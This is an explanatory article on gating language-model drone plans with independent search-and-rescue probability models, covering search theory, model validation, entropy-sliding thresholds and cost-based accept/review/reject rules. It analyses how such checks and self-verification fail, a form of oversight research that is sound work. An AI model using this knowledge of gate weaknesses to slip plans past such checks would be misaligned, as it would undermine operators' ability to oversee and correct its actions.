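# Using independent domain probability models to veto language model plans

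## What it means for a probability model to veto a language model's plan

A probability veto is a check on a language model's plans. The language model suggests an action, such as which area a rescue drone should search next. A domain model, which is a statistical model of the task built separately from the language model, then assigns a probability to the plan's intended outcome. If that probability is too low, the system does not carry out the plan automatically. It refers the plan to a person, continues with its current task or requests another plan.

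The check is worth having because language models interpret unfamiliar things well but inconsistently. In *Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms*, Cleland-Huang, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues (2025) showed a language model a picture of a damaged blue bicycle and told it that the missing cyclist rode a red one. They asked twice whether the bicycle was relevant to the search, and the model answered yes once and no once.

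Suppose a three-year-old girl with red mittens has disappeared near Kittitas, Washington. Ten minutes after the last reliable sign of her, a drone photographs a pair of red mittens several kilometres away, and the language model planner proposes searching the stream beside them. The mittens match her description, but a map of where lost people are likely to be gives the stream almost no probability, because no three-year-old walks that far in ten minutes. That low probability vetoes the plan, so the drone continues its current search while a human operator looks at the picture. The girl and the mittens come from test scenarios in *Cognition Envelopes for Bounded Decision Making in Autonomous UAS Operations* (Alarcón Granadeno, Russell Bernal and colleagues, 2026), and some versions place the clue far from her last known point.

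The system has five parts, and any probability veto needs some version of each. The planner is OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is prompted in sequence to describe the clue, rate its relevance, choose areas to search and decide who should carry out the task. The evidence consists of the last known point, the time since then, a profile of the missing person and terrain data. A domain model called pSAR uses this evidence to calculate a probability for every search area. The gate compares the proposed area with the others and returns accept, alert or reject. The fallback applies when the gate returns alert or reject, in which case the drone continues its current task and an operator reviews the plan.

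Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues call the general arrangement a Cognition Envelope, and define it as a tuple ⟨d, e, M, s, G⟩:

- d is the candidate decision from the language model system (search the stream);
- e is the external evidence and context available at that moment;
- M is an external model that evaluates d in the light of e;
- s = M(d, e) is the resulting signal, for instance a score or a list of failed checks;
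- G is the gating rule, which uses s to determine whether the system may carry out d or must defer, revise or escalate it.

This definition covers more than a probability veto. M may be a set of geometric constraints or a database of medical guidelines, and the drone system pairs pSAR with a simple estimate of time and battery use. The definition also requires M to be external but sets no test of how independent it must be. This matters in the drone system, where pSAR raises the probability of the areas around a clue before it checks the plan if the planner rates that clue as at least moderately relevant. A planner that misjudges the mittens can therefore raise the score of the area it wants to search. Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence used by the planner and by M may overlap.

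### How it differs from other checks

The simplest alternative is self-critique, in which the planner reviews its own plan, but a model that has made an error tends to miss it on a second look. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six vision-language models, which answered questions about medical images and then judged, in a fresh context, whether their own answers were correct. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. General leniency explains only part of this. When every model judged wrong answers from all six without being told which model had written them, each model's odds of accepting its own were 2.32 to 8.53 times higher. When a model solved the problem again without seeing its original answer, it made the same or a compatible error 79.0% of the time.

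Those were open-weight models of modest size, and stronger ones may do better, but other models show the same pattern. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that, on average, models failed to correct 64.5% of errors in their own output that they could correct when the same errors came from outside. Claude Sonnet 4, a leading model of its time, failed to correct 41.4%. *VReAct* (2026), a pilot study of verification for language model agents, attributes the problem to having the same model judge its own work from the same evidence, which makes the judge least reliable where the first attempt was least reliable.

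Self-critique can work, however. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, had GPT-4 write and then criticise solutions to formal puzzles, and results mostly got worse, partly because GPT-4 rejected valid solutions. But Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, later raised the success of Gemini 1.5 Pro on a block-stacking benchmark from 49.8% to 89.3% with self-critique alone. They used a newer model, but they also put the preconditions and effects of every action into the prompt and had the model check the plan one action at a time, so it had all the information it needed to find a mistake. No such rules determine how far a frightened toddler walks, and a second look at the same photograph adds no information about it.

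Jin and colleagues cut false acceptances by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best rival method by making the verdict depend on one specific observation that would distinguish the answer from a competing one. They used the same model throughout, so the benefit of a domain model probably lies less in its being a different program than in the evidence it brings in. This is still an inference. Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues expect their envelope to do better than self-critique, but have not compared the two.

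A safety envelope, by contrast, limits physical behaviour. Cleland-Huang and colleagues list minimum altitude, maximum distance from home, geofences and a battery reserve as limits that a drone may not violate, whatever the planner proposes. The flight to the stream could respect all these limits and still be a poor use of the drone. Flying with a low battery is unsafe even when the search area is promising, so a system needs both checks.

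Logical rule-checkers test a plan against explicit rules. In the block-stacking puzzles of Stechly and colleagues, a program called VAL goes through the actions in order, checking that each action's preconditions hold at that point and that the final state meets the goal. A failure under VAL is conclusive as long as the rules describe the task correctly. *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (2025) describes a looser checker, VerifyLLM, which uses temporal logic, a notation for the order of events, to help a language model spot contradictions and missing prerequisites.

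A probability model can show that a plan is unlikely to be right, but not that it is wrong. The girl could still be at the stream, since somebody may have driven her there. Robert Koester's *Lost Person Behavior* (2008), a handbook of statistics from past searches, warns that every lost person is unique, even within a category such as hunters or campers. If the map gives an area a 2% chance, and is right about such areas, then one in fifty vetoes of them will block the area where the person is. That is a reason to hold the plan back for a closer look rather than delete it.

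### The probabilities behind the gate

Most of the vocabulary comes from search theory, which began with the work of B. O. Koopman and his colleagues in the US Navy's Antisubmarine Warfare Operations Research Group during the Second World War (Richardson, 1986, *Search Theory*). Koopman's classified report *Search and Screening* followed in 1946. The US Coast Guard applied it to civilian rescue in the 1950s, and the first National Search and Rescue Manual appeared in 1959 (Cooper, Frost and Robe, 2003, *Compatibility of Land SAR Procedures with Search Theory*). Cooper, Frost and Robe found that land search had borrowed from the theory only piecemeal.

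Probability of area (POA) is the probability that the missing person is in a given area. Maritime searchers call it probability of containment, and Koester treats the two terms as virtually identical. Probability of detection (POD) is the probability that a search of the area finds the person if the person is there. Multiplying POA by POD gives the probability of success, so a search of an area with a POA of 60% and a POD of 75% has a 45% chance of finding the person. Dense forest with a POA of 30% and a POD of 20% from the air gives a 6% chance, while open ground with a POA of 10% and a POD of 80% gives 8%. A veto gate that compares areas by POA alone, as the one in the drone system does, would favour the forest even though a search of the open ground is more likely to succeed.

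Suppose the search of the 60% area finds nothing. The 60% was the prior, the probability before this new evidence, and the posterior is the probability after it. The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996) works through this example and gets 15%, which is 60% times the 25% chance of missing a person who is there. The posterior is about 27%, because the rest of the map still holds its original 40%, which makes the new total 55%, and the area's share of that is 15/55. The 15% figure is useful for bookkeeping, since the 45 points subtracted from the original 60% equal the chance that the search would have succeeded by now. But a gate with a 20% threshold would reject a second search of the area if it used 15% and accept it if it used 27%.

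Thresholds are meaningful only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that they match observed frequencies. Of the areas to which a calibrated map gives 20%, about one in five should contain the person. Calibration alone is not enough. If lost people were spread evenly over fifty areas in the long run, a map that always gave each area 2% would be perfectly calibrated but would give a gate no basis for preferring one plan to another. A planner's own stated confidence also cannot replace a domain model without testing. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a study of six frontier language models guessing an author's age, DeepSeek V4 had the lowest accuracy and stated the highest confidence.

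### Four outcomes

A false veto occurs when the gate stops a good plan, and a missed error occurs when it passes a bad one. A plan sent to a person for review counts as stopped because the system does not carry it out automatically. Coverage is the share of all plans that the gate passes without review.

How these outcomes balance depends on the planner as much as on the gate. Take a gate that passes 90% of good plans and 30% of bad ones, and put it behind two planners of different quality, each with 1,000 plans:

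| | Planner right 80% of the time | Planner right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Good plans passed | 720 | 855 |
| Good plans stopped (false vetoes) | 80 | 95 |
| Bad plans passed (missed errors) | 60 | 15 |
| Bad plans stopped | 140 | 35 |
| Coverage | 78% | 87% |
| Accepted plans that are good | 92% | 98% |
| Vetoes that are false | 36% | 73% |

With the better planner, nearly three in four vetoes are mistakes, even though the gate is the same. An operator who sees mostly false alarms may well start approving plans without checking them. The calculation also favors the gate, because it assumes that a better planner's errors are no harder to catch. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026), a theoretical note on repeated checking, cites evidence that they are harder to catch.

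Filling in such a table for a real system requires a standard for what a good plan is, which is hard to define in search. The best area on the map may have a POA of only 30%, so most searches of it would fail. Counting a plan as good only if it finds the person would therefore label most sensible plans bad. Counting a plan as good if the domain model ranks it highly would always make the gate look right, because the gate relies on the same model. A fair standard has to come from outside both models, for example from the places where searchers eventually found people, over enough cases to average out luck. Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues report how often their gate accepted, queried and rejected plans, but not which plans were right, so none of the four cells can be filled in for their system.

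### When a veto helps

A veto improves on using the planner alone only if the domain model is accurate, it fails on different cases from the planner, and something sensible happens after the veto.

Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues warn that flaws in a checker, such as a domain model, can silently allow unsafe actions or block valid ones. Even a correctly programmed model can be wrong if its data come from a different group of people. Koester keeps separate statistics for different kinds of people because their activities, abilities and surroundings probably affect how far they travel. A map based on hunters' records could be badly wrong about a toddler.

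An accurate domain model can still fail on the same plans as the language model. If it is right in 95% of cases, it adds almost nothing when the remaining 5% are the cases in which the planner goes wrong. Han therefore insists that a checker's false acceptance rate be estimated from the planner's own errors, since a checker can be excellent at catching random mistakes and poor at catching those the planner tends to make. Adding more checks with the same blind spot does not solve the problem. If half of all plans are good and a fifth of the bad ones pass every check of a given kind, then by Han's formula at most 83% of accepted plans are good, however many such checks the system runs.

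What happens after a veto matters because stopping a plan does not produce a better one, and delay in a search can harm the missing person. The drone loses little by continuing its current task while an operator reviews the mittens, if that task was a good one. Koester describes a more serious delay, in which managers held over 100 people in the staging area for four hours while they settled the formal search area. Once teams went out, a simple quick search soon located the missing youngster.

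## Building the probability model that does the checking

Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues describe the structure of pSAR, the drone system's domain model, but not its parameter values or the exact formulas for its two main components.

### From terrain to a score

pSAR starts with a map that combines satellite images with public data on elevation, water, forests, roads and trails. The system divides the map into a grid of equal cells and labels each with its main terrain type, such as trail, lake or forest. Neighbouring cells of the same type form a cluster, and the system splits large clusters into compact areas. These are the areas that the planner can propose, for instance one stretch of the stream beside the mittens.

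pSAR then estimates the shortest walking time from the last known point to every cell. A route can pass from a cell to any of its eight neighbours, and each step takes the distance between the cells' centres divided by a walking speed. The speed depends on terrain, slope, water, weather and the person's age and fitness. A cell just across a river can therefore be a long way off in time.

The reachability weight, R(c), compares this walking time with the time since the last sighting. Cells within reach get a high weight, and the weight falls gradually beyond them because the person's pace and the elapsed time are both uncertain. Suppose the stream is 3 km from the toddler's last known point, she walks at 2 km/h, and ten minutes have passed. She would need 90 minutes to reach the stream, so she is 80 minutes short. If the weight is 1 for cells within reach and shrinks by a factor of e (about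 2.7) for every 20 minutes she falls short, the stream gets e⁻⁴, or about 0.018, and its weight would rise to 1 over the next 80 minutes.

Affinity, A(c), represents the pull of the surroundings on a lost person. pSAR covers 11 types of feature, including roads, waterways, shorelines, woodland edges, buildings and open ground. Each has a strength, and its influence fades smoothly with distance. Multiplying the values for all the features gives A(c), and multiplying again by reachability gives the cell's probability:

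p(c) ∝ R(c) × A(c)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to"; the values still have to be scaled to add up to 1. If the stream triples the affinity of the cells beside it, each of them gets 3 × 0.018, or 0.054. An ordinary cell near the last known point gets 1, so the cells by the stream are still less likely because of their distance.

Multiplying the components lets any one of them rule out a cell. *Terrain-Aware Thompson Sampling for Multi-Drone Search and Rescue* (2026) describes a map that instead averages five submodels, each with a weight of 0.2. If four components give a cell a relative weight of 1 and the fifth gives 0.01, the average is 0.80 but the product is 0.01. The product is better if the fifth value is low because a lake blocks the way, but worse if it is low because of a bad parameter. Multiplication can also count the same attraction several times. A trail along a wooded shore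 scores higher for the trail, the shore and the edge of the wood, even if lost people there are only following the trail.

To score a search area, pSAR adds up the probabilities of its cells, which gives the area's POA. It then divides by the number of unsearched cells and rescales the results so that they add up to 1 over all areas:

q(area) = (POA ÷ cells) / (sum of POA ÷ cells over all areas)

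An area with a POA of 0.05 over 20 cells has 0.0025 per cell, while an area with 0.30 over 300 cells has 0.001. The small area therefore gets two and a half times the score, although the person is six times as likely to be in the large one. This ranking makes sense if every cell takes equally long to search, because the first hour in the small area then covers more probability. But q is not the probability that the person is in the area.

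Taken literally, the formula can also raise an area's score after a failed search, because it adds up the probability of all the cells in the area but divides by the number of unsearched cells only. Suppose a drone searches half of the 20-cell area with a POD of 0.7 and finds nothing. The searched half keeps 0.0075 of its original 0.025, so the area holds 0.0325. Dividing by the ten unsearched cells gives a score of 0.00325, up from 0.0025 before the search. Summing and dividing over the same cells avoids this, as does setting searched cells to zero, though the second fix treats a POD of 0.7 as if it were 1.

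### Updating the map after a failed search

Hill (2012), in *Cognition in the woods*, a study of how search planners judge probabilities, gives the general formulas behind the earlier example, in which a failed search cut an area from 60% to 27%:

- searched area: new POA = POA × (1 − POD) / (1 − POA × POD)
- every other area: new POA = its own old POA / (1 − POA × POD)

In both lines, the divisor uses the POA and POD of the searched area. It is the probability that the search would fail.

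Suppose a ravine has a POA of 0.40, a forest 0.35 and scrubland 0.25, and a team searches the ravine with a POD of 0.7 and finds nothing. The search had a 0.28 chance of success, so the divisor is 0.72. The ravine falls to 0.12/0.72, or about 0.17. The forest rises to 0.35/0.72, or about 0.49, and the scrubland to 0.25/0.72, or about 0.35. The forest is now the most likely area, even though the team hasn't searched it.

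The result is only as accurate as the POD. If dense undergrowth had in fact cut the team's POD to 0.3, the ravine's probability should have fallen only to 0.32. A gate using the wrong POD would undervalue a second search there by almost half.

The three areas in this example add up to 1, which assumes that the person is in one of them. Search planners normally set aside some probability for the "rest of the world", everywhere outside the search area. This probability grows with each failed search, until it is high enough to justify looking further afield. Suppose it starts at 5% and teams search the whole area three times, each time with an independent POD of 0.7. It rises to 15%, then 37%, then 66%. If it starts at 1%, it reaches only 27% after the same searches, and if it starts at zero, it stays at zero. According to Hill, the most common reason for failing to find a lost person in reasonable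 time is that the person had left the search area and planners extended it too late. The formula for q has no "rest of the world" term, since its scores add up to 1 over the areas on the map. A domain model built this way could therefore keep vetoing plans to widen the search after repeated failures had made those plans sensible.

Clues also change pSAR's map around the spot where they lie, and a clue that points in a direction raises the probability along the implied route. Weaker evidence has a smaller effect.

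### Why a low probability does not condemn a plan

The earlier comparison of forest and open ground left out the time that a search takes. Sava, Twardy and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating Lost Person Behavior Models*, summarise the rule from search theory: send searchers where they will sweep up the most probability per unit of time. Here are the three areas after the failed search, with invented search times and detection probabilities, and assuming that a second pass through the ravine is as effective as the first:

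| Area | POA | POD | Time needed | Chance of success | Percentage points per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ravine, again | 17% | 70% | 0.5 hours | 12% | 23 |
| Forest | 49% | 40% | 3 hours | 19% | 6 |
| Scrub | 35% | 60% | 2 hours | 21% | 10 |

The ravine has by far the lowest POA but is the best choice for the next half hour. A gate that rejected everything with a POA under 20% would veto it.

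Dividing by the number of cells partly accounts for this, because small areas usually take less time to search. But q ignores POD, and so does the drone system's separate check on time and battery use. In *Leveraging Probabilistic Reasoning in Deterministic Planning for Large-Scale Autonomous Search-and-Tracking*, Bernardini, Fox and colleagues describe a system that uses POA, POD and time to plan how a drone should look for a car on a road network. When the planner adds a search to a sequence, it assumes that all the earlier searches failed and updates the probability of each destination the car may be heading for. It then scores the sequence by the probability of finding the car minus a penalty for the expected time. A veto could use the same score and stop a plan only when another available plan is clearly better.

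### How well lost-person models predict

Most search planners who use statistics use the ring model, which draws circles around the starting point, sized to contain 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% of people of the same category in past searches. Dacey, Whitsed and Laidlaw (2025), in *Visualising Agent-Based Model Outputs to Enhance Decision-Making in Search and Rescue Operations*, found no evidence that search teams use any more elaborate spatial model to set search areas in real operations.

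Sava and colleagues compared the ring model with two others on 376 past searches. The watershed model counts how many drainage basins the person crossed, because ridges are barriers to walking. The third model combines rings and watersheds. For each search they calculated r, the share of the map that the model ranked above the place where the person was found, plus half the share that tied with it. The score is R = (0.5 − r)/0.5, which is 1 for a perfect map, 0 on average for a random one and −1 for the worst possible.

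| Model | All 376 searches | Arizona | New York | Yosemite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rings | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Watersheds | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Combined | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.83 |

A score of 0.78 means that, on average, 11% of the map ranked ahead of the right place, or about 69 square kilometres of each 25 km by 25 km map. The ring model is useful for deciding where a drone should start, but it is a weak basis for ruling out a particular valley. In Arizona, even the combined model ranked about 107 square kilometres ahead of the right place.

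The combined model's lead over the rings is statistically significant but small, and may be partly an artefact because the model's probabilities come from counts of 355 cases in the same pool of records that supplied the test cases. Sava and colleagues describe no held-out set. The score also depends only on the order in which a map ranks its cells. If three equal-sized areas have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, squaring and rescaling them gives about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. The ranking and score stay the same, but the last area's probability falls from 40% of the top area's to 16%. The drone system's gate uses this ratio as well as the ranking, so the change could turn an acceptance into a veto.

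Newer models simulate a lost person's movements thousands of times. In *An agent-based model reveals lost person behavior*, Hashimoto, Heintzman and colleagues (2022) gave simulated hikers six behaviours, such as following a trail, walking in one direction or staying put. They tried 462 mixtures of these on 65 real incidents. The best average mixture was 56% walking in one direction and 38% following trails and other linear features. They then refitted the mixture 65 times, each time leaving out one incident to predict. In 58.5% of incidents the fitted mixture did better than 95% of the original 462, and in 98.5% it did better than half of them.

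This is a proper held-out test, but it compares the model only with other versions of itself, so it does not show that the simulation beats simple rings. It also measures how close each simulated path came to the real location at any time in 100 hours, and a path can pass near a place without ending there. The 65 incidents exclude everyone found within 1 km of the starting point, although most lost people do not go far.

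In *Predictive Probability Density Mapping for Search and Rescue Using An Agent-Based Approach*, Ewers, Anderson and Thomson (2024) simulated hikers on the Scottish island of Arran who head for paths, buildings, trees or water. They compared the kinds of terrain where the simulated hikers ended up with the kinds recorded in real searches. On a measure of divergence where lower is better, the model scored 61.56 and randomly chosen locations scored 159.16. The model's predecessor, also a detailed simulation of human behaviour, scored 306.02, which is worse than chance. The comparison tested only terrain types, so a map that put the hiker beside the wrong building would score as well as one that put the hiker beside the right one.

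A language model can also guess locations directly. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the same 65 incidents that Hashimoto and colleagues used. The researchers showed a model a terrain map with the starting point marked and asked for the coordinates where the hiker was likely to be. They tried four prompts that told the model to consider human movement and prominent features, and the best one reduced the average error by only 11 metres. That prompt reduced the error by 170 metres in the 36 cases where GPT-5.5 classified the hiker's location as near a prominent feature, but the remaining error was still 2,410 metres, and nobody can identify those cases before finding the hiker. The test was also easier than a real search, because the researchers chose each map's width so that the hiker's location would fit inside it. The model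 also gave only a single point instead of a probability map, so a gate couldn't use its answer to judge a different area.

### Where the numbers come from

Each of these models needs parameters, such as how far toddlers walk or how strongly trails attract hikers. A builder can estimate them by counting past cases, asking experts or asking a language model.

Counts are the best starting point because anyone can check them. The main source for lost people is the International Search and Rescue Incident Database (ISRID), which Koester created and which now covers more than 145,000 searches. But when Sava and colleagues did their study, only 376 cases, including some added from Yosemite, had reliable coordinates for both the start and the end. dbS-SAR's *Limitations of ISRID Statistics* warns that some data are certainly wrong, that cultural differences may matter and that the database doesn't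 account for terrain or local history. Hikers in a given wood often make the same mistake and turn up in the same place, which a worldwide average cannot reflect.

Dividing the data into categories also quickly leaves some categories with few cases. The ring table for hikers has 568 cases for temperate mountains but only eight for urban areas, where it gives only a median. Ewers and colleagues point out that in Koester's data, the circle containing 95% of cases is 5.65 times as wide for children aged 12 to 15 as for those aged 10 to 12. Some of that difference may be real, but a gate that used these circles could veto a plan for an 11-year-old and accept the same plan for a 13-year-old.

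Zero counts are the most dangerous. If the builder enters a probability of zero, no later evidence can raise it, because each update multiplies the old value. None of the 355 people in the combined model's data was both inside the 75% ring and three or more watersheds away, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.8%. Adding a small fraction of a case to every category before dividing by the total keeps a small sample from causing a permanent veto.

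Experts can supply what the records lack, but their answers depend on how they are asked. Hill gave 32 experienced men a fictional case of a missing deer hunter. They first estimated the chance that he was inside the search area. Half then judged its five segments one by one, while the others judged five ways he could have left. For 25 of the 32, the parts added up to more than their original figure for the whole. Those who considered the exits had first given him a 19% chance of having left, but their five separate estimates added up to 72% on average. Experience did not help. Software can rescale such numbers to add up to 1, but rescaling does not identify which were too high. The case had no true answer, so the study shows only that the estimates were inconsistent. Hill suggests having half of the planners consider the segments first and the other half the exits.

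The people who build models are also experts of this kind. Ewers and colleagues hand-tuned the size of stream that a simulated hiker would refuse to cross. *Terrain-Aware Thompson Sampling for Multi-Drone Search and Rescue* uses equal weights by default because it has no learned combination.

Asking a language model for the probabilities is the easiest option, but its estimates are the hardest to defend because nobody can trace them to a set of cases. It can give a plausible number for any category, even one with no records. If the planner is a similar model, the checker may also make the same mistakes. The poor location guesses are a reason to treat a language model's estimates as provisional, and to ask several times in different words to see whether the answers agree. They do not prove that it would be equally bad at estimating general rates, which is a different task.

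A builder can safely use such an estimate by giving it the weight of a few imaginary cases. Suppose a language model estimates that 30% of lost toddlers are found near water, and the builder counts that as three out of ten cases. If real records then show four out of 40, the combined estimate is seven out of 50, or 14%. If they show 40 out of 400, it is about 10.5%, and the original guess has little effect. The same method works for an expert's estimate.

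### Testing the model before it can veto anything

The builder should set aside test cases before choosing any parameters, and should hold out whole regions as well as single searches. The combined model does not score above 0.8 in Arizona, though a team that tuned it on New York and Yosemite might expect it to. MapScore, the website that Sava and colleagues set up to score probability maps, closed for lack of use, but its test cases from all three places are still free to download. Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues tested pSAR on constructed missions, so it has no score against real find locations.

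The test cases should also resemble the ones in which the veto will operate. According to Sava and colleagues, routine first checks of the most likely places resolve over 90% of searches within a few hours. A model could score well overall by predicting these easy searches, yet do badly on the long ones in which a drone is following up distant clues. The long searches need a separate score, using the map as it stood after the early searches had failed. People who were never found are missing from the records, which probably understate the chance that a missing person is in the rest of the world.

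A gate with numerical thresholds needs calibration checks as well as ranking tests, especially at low probabilities, where the vetoes happen. Suppose the model gave a probability of about 5% to each of 400 areas across many past searches. About 20 of them should have contained the person. If 40 did, the gate has been blocking the right area twice as often as its designers believed, and a gap that large would rarely occur by chance.

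A model can predict the right total and still be wrong for every subgroup. Suppose that half of those 400 areas came from searches for hunters and half from searches for toddlers, and that searchers found hunters in 18 areas and toddlers in two. The total of 20 matches the prediction, but the true rate was 9% for hunters and 1% for toddlers. The gate would veto too many good plans for hunters and pass too many bad ones for toddlers. With so few cases in each group, the builder should report the uncertainty along with the rate, and send plans for poorly covered groups to a person.

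Finally, a model that was accurate on old searches can fail on new ones. The ring model assumes that the missing person has stopped moving by the time the search begins. *Terrain-Informed UAV Path Planning for Mountain Search* argues that drones undermine this assumption because they can arrive while the person is still walking. Maps also go out of date. Hashimoto and colleagues note that theirs may not match the terrain at the time of each incident. Dacey and colleagues based their simulation on volunteers with GPS trackers at four Australian sites, who were following planned routes and were not lost. They say the simulation needs further validation before use in other environments. Before a search begins, the system can at least compare the person's category, the terrain and the elapsed time with the cases used to build the model. If few of those cases are similar, the model can still advise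 the operator, but it should not stop a plan on its own.

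## Setting the rule that accepts, queries or rejects a plan

After the domain model scores every search area, the drone system's gate judges the proposed area by comparing its score with the others in two ways. The percentile rank, r, is the area's position in the list sorted by score, from 1 for the top area to 0 for the bottom one. The ratio to the top, ρ (rho), is the area's score divided by the best area's score. Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues use both because an area can rank second and still have only a tenth of the top score.

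The gate also measures how spread out the scores are, using normalised entropy:

H = −(sum of q × ln q over all areas) / ln(number of areas)

H is 0 when one area has the whole score and 1 when all areas score the same. Each of the gate's four thresholds has a strict value for H = 0 and a loose value for H = 1, and slides between them in a straight line:

threshold = strict + H × (loose − strict)

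The gate then applies three rules in order:

- accept the plan if r and ρ both reach their acceptance thresholds;
- otherwise send it to an operator (an alert) if either r or ρ reaches its alert threshold;
- otherwise reject it.

Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues print none of the eight strict and loose values in their paper, so the numbers below are invented.

| Threshold | Strict (H = 0) | Loose (H = 1) | At H = 0.87 |
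|---|---|---|---|
| Accept, rank | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Accept, ratio | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Alert, rank | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Alert, ratio | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

Suppose five areas score 0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. The sum of q × ln q is −1.39 and ln 5 is 1.61, so H is about 0.87. The planner proposes the third area, which has a rank of 0.5 and a ratio of 0.15/0.40, or 0.375. Only the rank is high enough for acceptance, but both exceed their alert thresholds, so an operator reviews the plan. At the strict threshold values, the gate would have rejected it.

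An entropy of 0.87 is high for a map whose best area scores eight times as much as its worst. Even if one area scored 0.80 and the other four 0.05 each, H would still be 0.48. With only a few candidates, the gate therefore operates near its most lenient setting unless the map is very sharply peaked.

### What an uncertain map can justify

The sliding thresholds are meant to involve people more when the domain model is unsure. The alert thresholds do this, because loosening them sends some plans to an operator that the gate would otherwise reject. But the acceptance thresholds loosen as well. Here is what happens to the five areas above, and to five areas with the nearly equal scores 0.22, 0.21, 0.20, 0.19 and 0.18, if the planner proposes each in turn:

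| Scores | Thresholds fixed at strict values | Sliding thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 to 0.05 | 1 accepted, 1 reviewed, 3 rejected | 2 accepted, 2 reviewed, 1 rejected |
| 0.22 to 0.18 | 1 accepted, 4 reviewed | 3 accepted, 2 reviewed |

On the flatter map, sliding the thresholds halves the number of reviews. When all the scores are nearly equal, every ratio is close to 1, so even the strict gate rejects nothing and loosening it can only turn reviews into acceptances. Different invented values would change the exact counts but not this mechanism.

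In an earlier design by the same team, Cleland-Huang and colleagues similarly let a drone switch between search strategies according to the entropy of its beliefs about them. When one strategy had a probability of 65%, the drone needed an operator's approval to leave it for another. When four strategies had between 21% and 23% each, the drone could switch among them without approval but had to notify the operator. The published rule for pSAR's gate does not include notifying the operator when a plan is accepted.

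Loosening the thresholds on a flat map is reasonable if the areas really are equally likely, because choosing the third of five instead of the first then loses almost nothing, and the clue available to the planner may justify the choice. But a map can also be flat because the builder had too little data to tell the areas apart, and entropy is the same in both cases. A flat map therefore gives little reason to reject a plan or to accept one, and a gate that accepts a plan on such a map has hardly checked it. Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues recommend conservative operation or human oversight when a checker's confidence in its own output is low. A builder could follow that advice by loosening only the alert thresholds and keeping the acceptance thresholds strict. In the example, the gate would then accept only the top area on either map, but more plans would need review.

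Low entropy doesn't make the map reliable either. If somebody enters the wrong last known point, the domain model may concentrate probability on the wrong valley. The gate is then at its strictest and vetoes the plans that would have led to the right valley.

### Relative and absolute thresholds

Both of pSAR's measures are relative, so the top area always has a rank and a ratio of 1, and the gate always accepts it, however unlikely the person is to be there. If repeated failed searches have raised to 66% the probability that the person has left the map, as in the earlier example, the gate would still accept the best remaining area, even though it may be hardly worth another search.

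The rank also depends on how the system divides the map. If it splits each of the two lowest areas in the example into ten equal pieces, the third area becomes third of 23 and its rank rises from 0.5 to 0.91, even though the area itself hasn't changed. Its ratio stays at 0.375 if the pieces have the same probability per cell as the areas they came from, which is a reason to give the ratio more weight.

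Absolute thresholds have the opposite weakness, because they can reject every option. If 50 areas each have a POA of 2%, a gate that requires at least 5% rejects them all, even though the drone has to search somewhere. Absolute thresholds suit decisions where doing nothing is acceptable. *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning* (2026) describes a gate for robot instructions that executes a plan if its combined risk score is at most 0.30, asks for clarification up to 0.70 and rejects it above that. The gate first checks three component scores against separate ceilings, so that two low scores cannot offset a high one.

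A search gate can use both a relative and an absolute threshold. The relative threshold identifies plans that are much worse than an available alternative. The absolute threshold, preferably a minimum chance of success per hour, indicates when to consider extending the map. Where to set each threshold depends on how serious the resulting errors would be.

### Deriving a threshold from costs

Let p be the probability that a plan is wrong. L_wrong is the loss from carrying out a bad plan, and L_veto is the loss from stopping a good one. Carrying out the plan has an expected loss of p × L_wrong, while vetoing it has an expected loss of (1 − p) × L_veto. The veto is better when

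p × L_wrong > (1 − p) × L_veto

which rearranges to

p > L_veto / (L_veto + L_wrong)

If accepting a bad plan wastes 40 minutes and a false veto wastes 10, the gate should veto any plan with more than a 20% chance of being wrong. If the two errors waste the same amount of time, the threshold is 50%.

A plan to search the best area is right even when the search will probably fail, so p for a search plan is not simply 1 − POA. The builder can estimate p from past plans with similar gate scores, judging each by the outside standard for a good plan described earlier. Suppose 200 past plans had a ratio to the top between 0.3 and 0.5, and 50 of them were wrong by that standard. A new plan in this range has a p of about 25%, so the gate should veto it at the costs above.

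The gate can also ask an operator, which incurs a loss c. If c is the same for every review and a review always leads to the right decision, asking has a lower expected loss than accepting the plan when p is above c/L_wrong, and a lower expected loss than rejecting it when p is below 1 − c/L_veto. With a five-minute review, the gate should accept plans with p below 12.5%, reject those with p above 50% and send the rest to the operator, including the 25% plan. A review that took more than eight minutes would never have the lowest expected loss.

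*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) applies this reasoning to robots that receive spoken or written instructions. It assigns a loss of 20 to executing an unsafe instruction and 4 to refusing a clear one. Asking a question has a loss of 1 if the instruction was clear and 2 if it was unsafe. The extra 1 is the expected loss from a one-in-twenty chance that the robot executes the unsafe instruction after the person confirms it. If an instruction must be either clear or unsafe, the robot minimises its expected loss by executing it when the probability that it is unsafe is below 5%, refusing above 60% and asking in between. Without the option of asking, it would execute below 17% and refuse above that, so adding the option narrows both the range in which it executes and the range in which it refuses.

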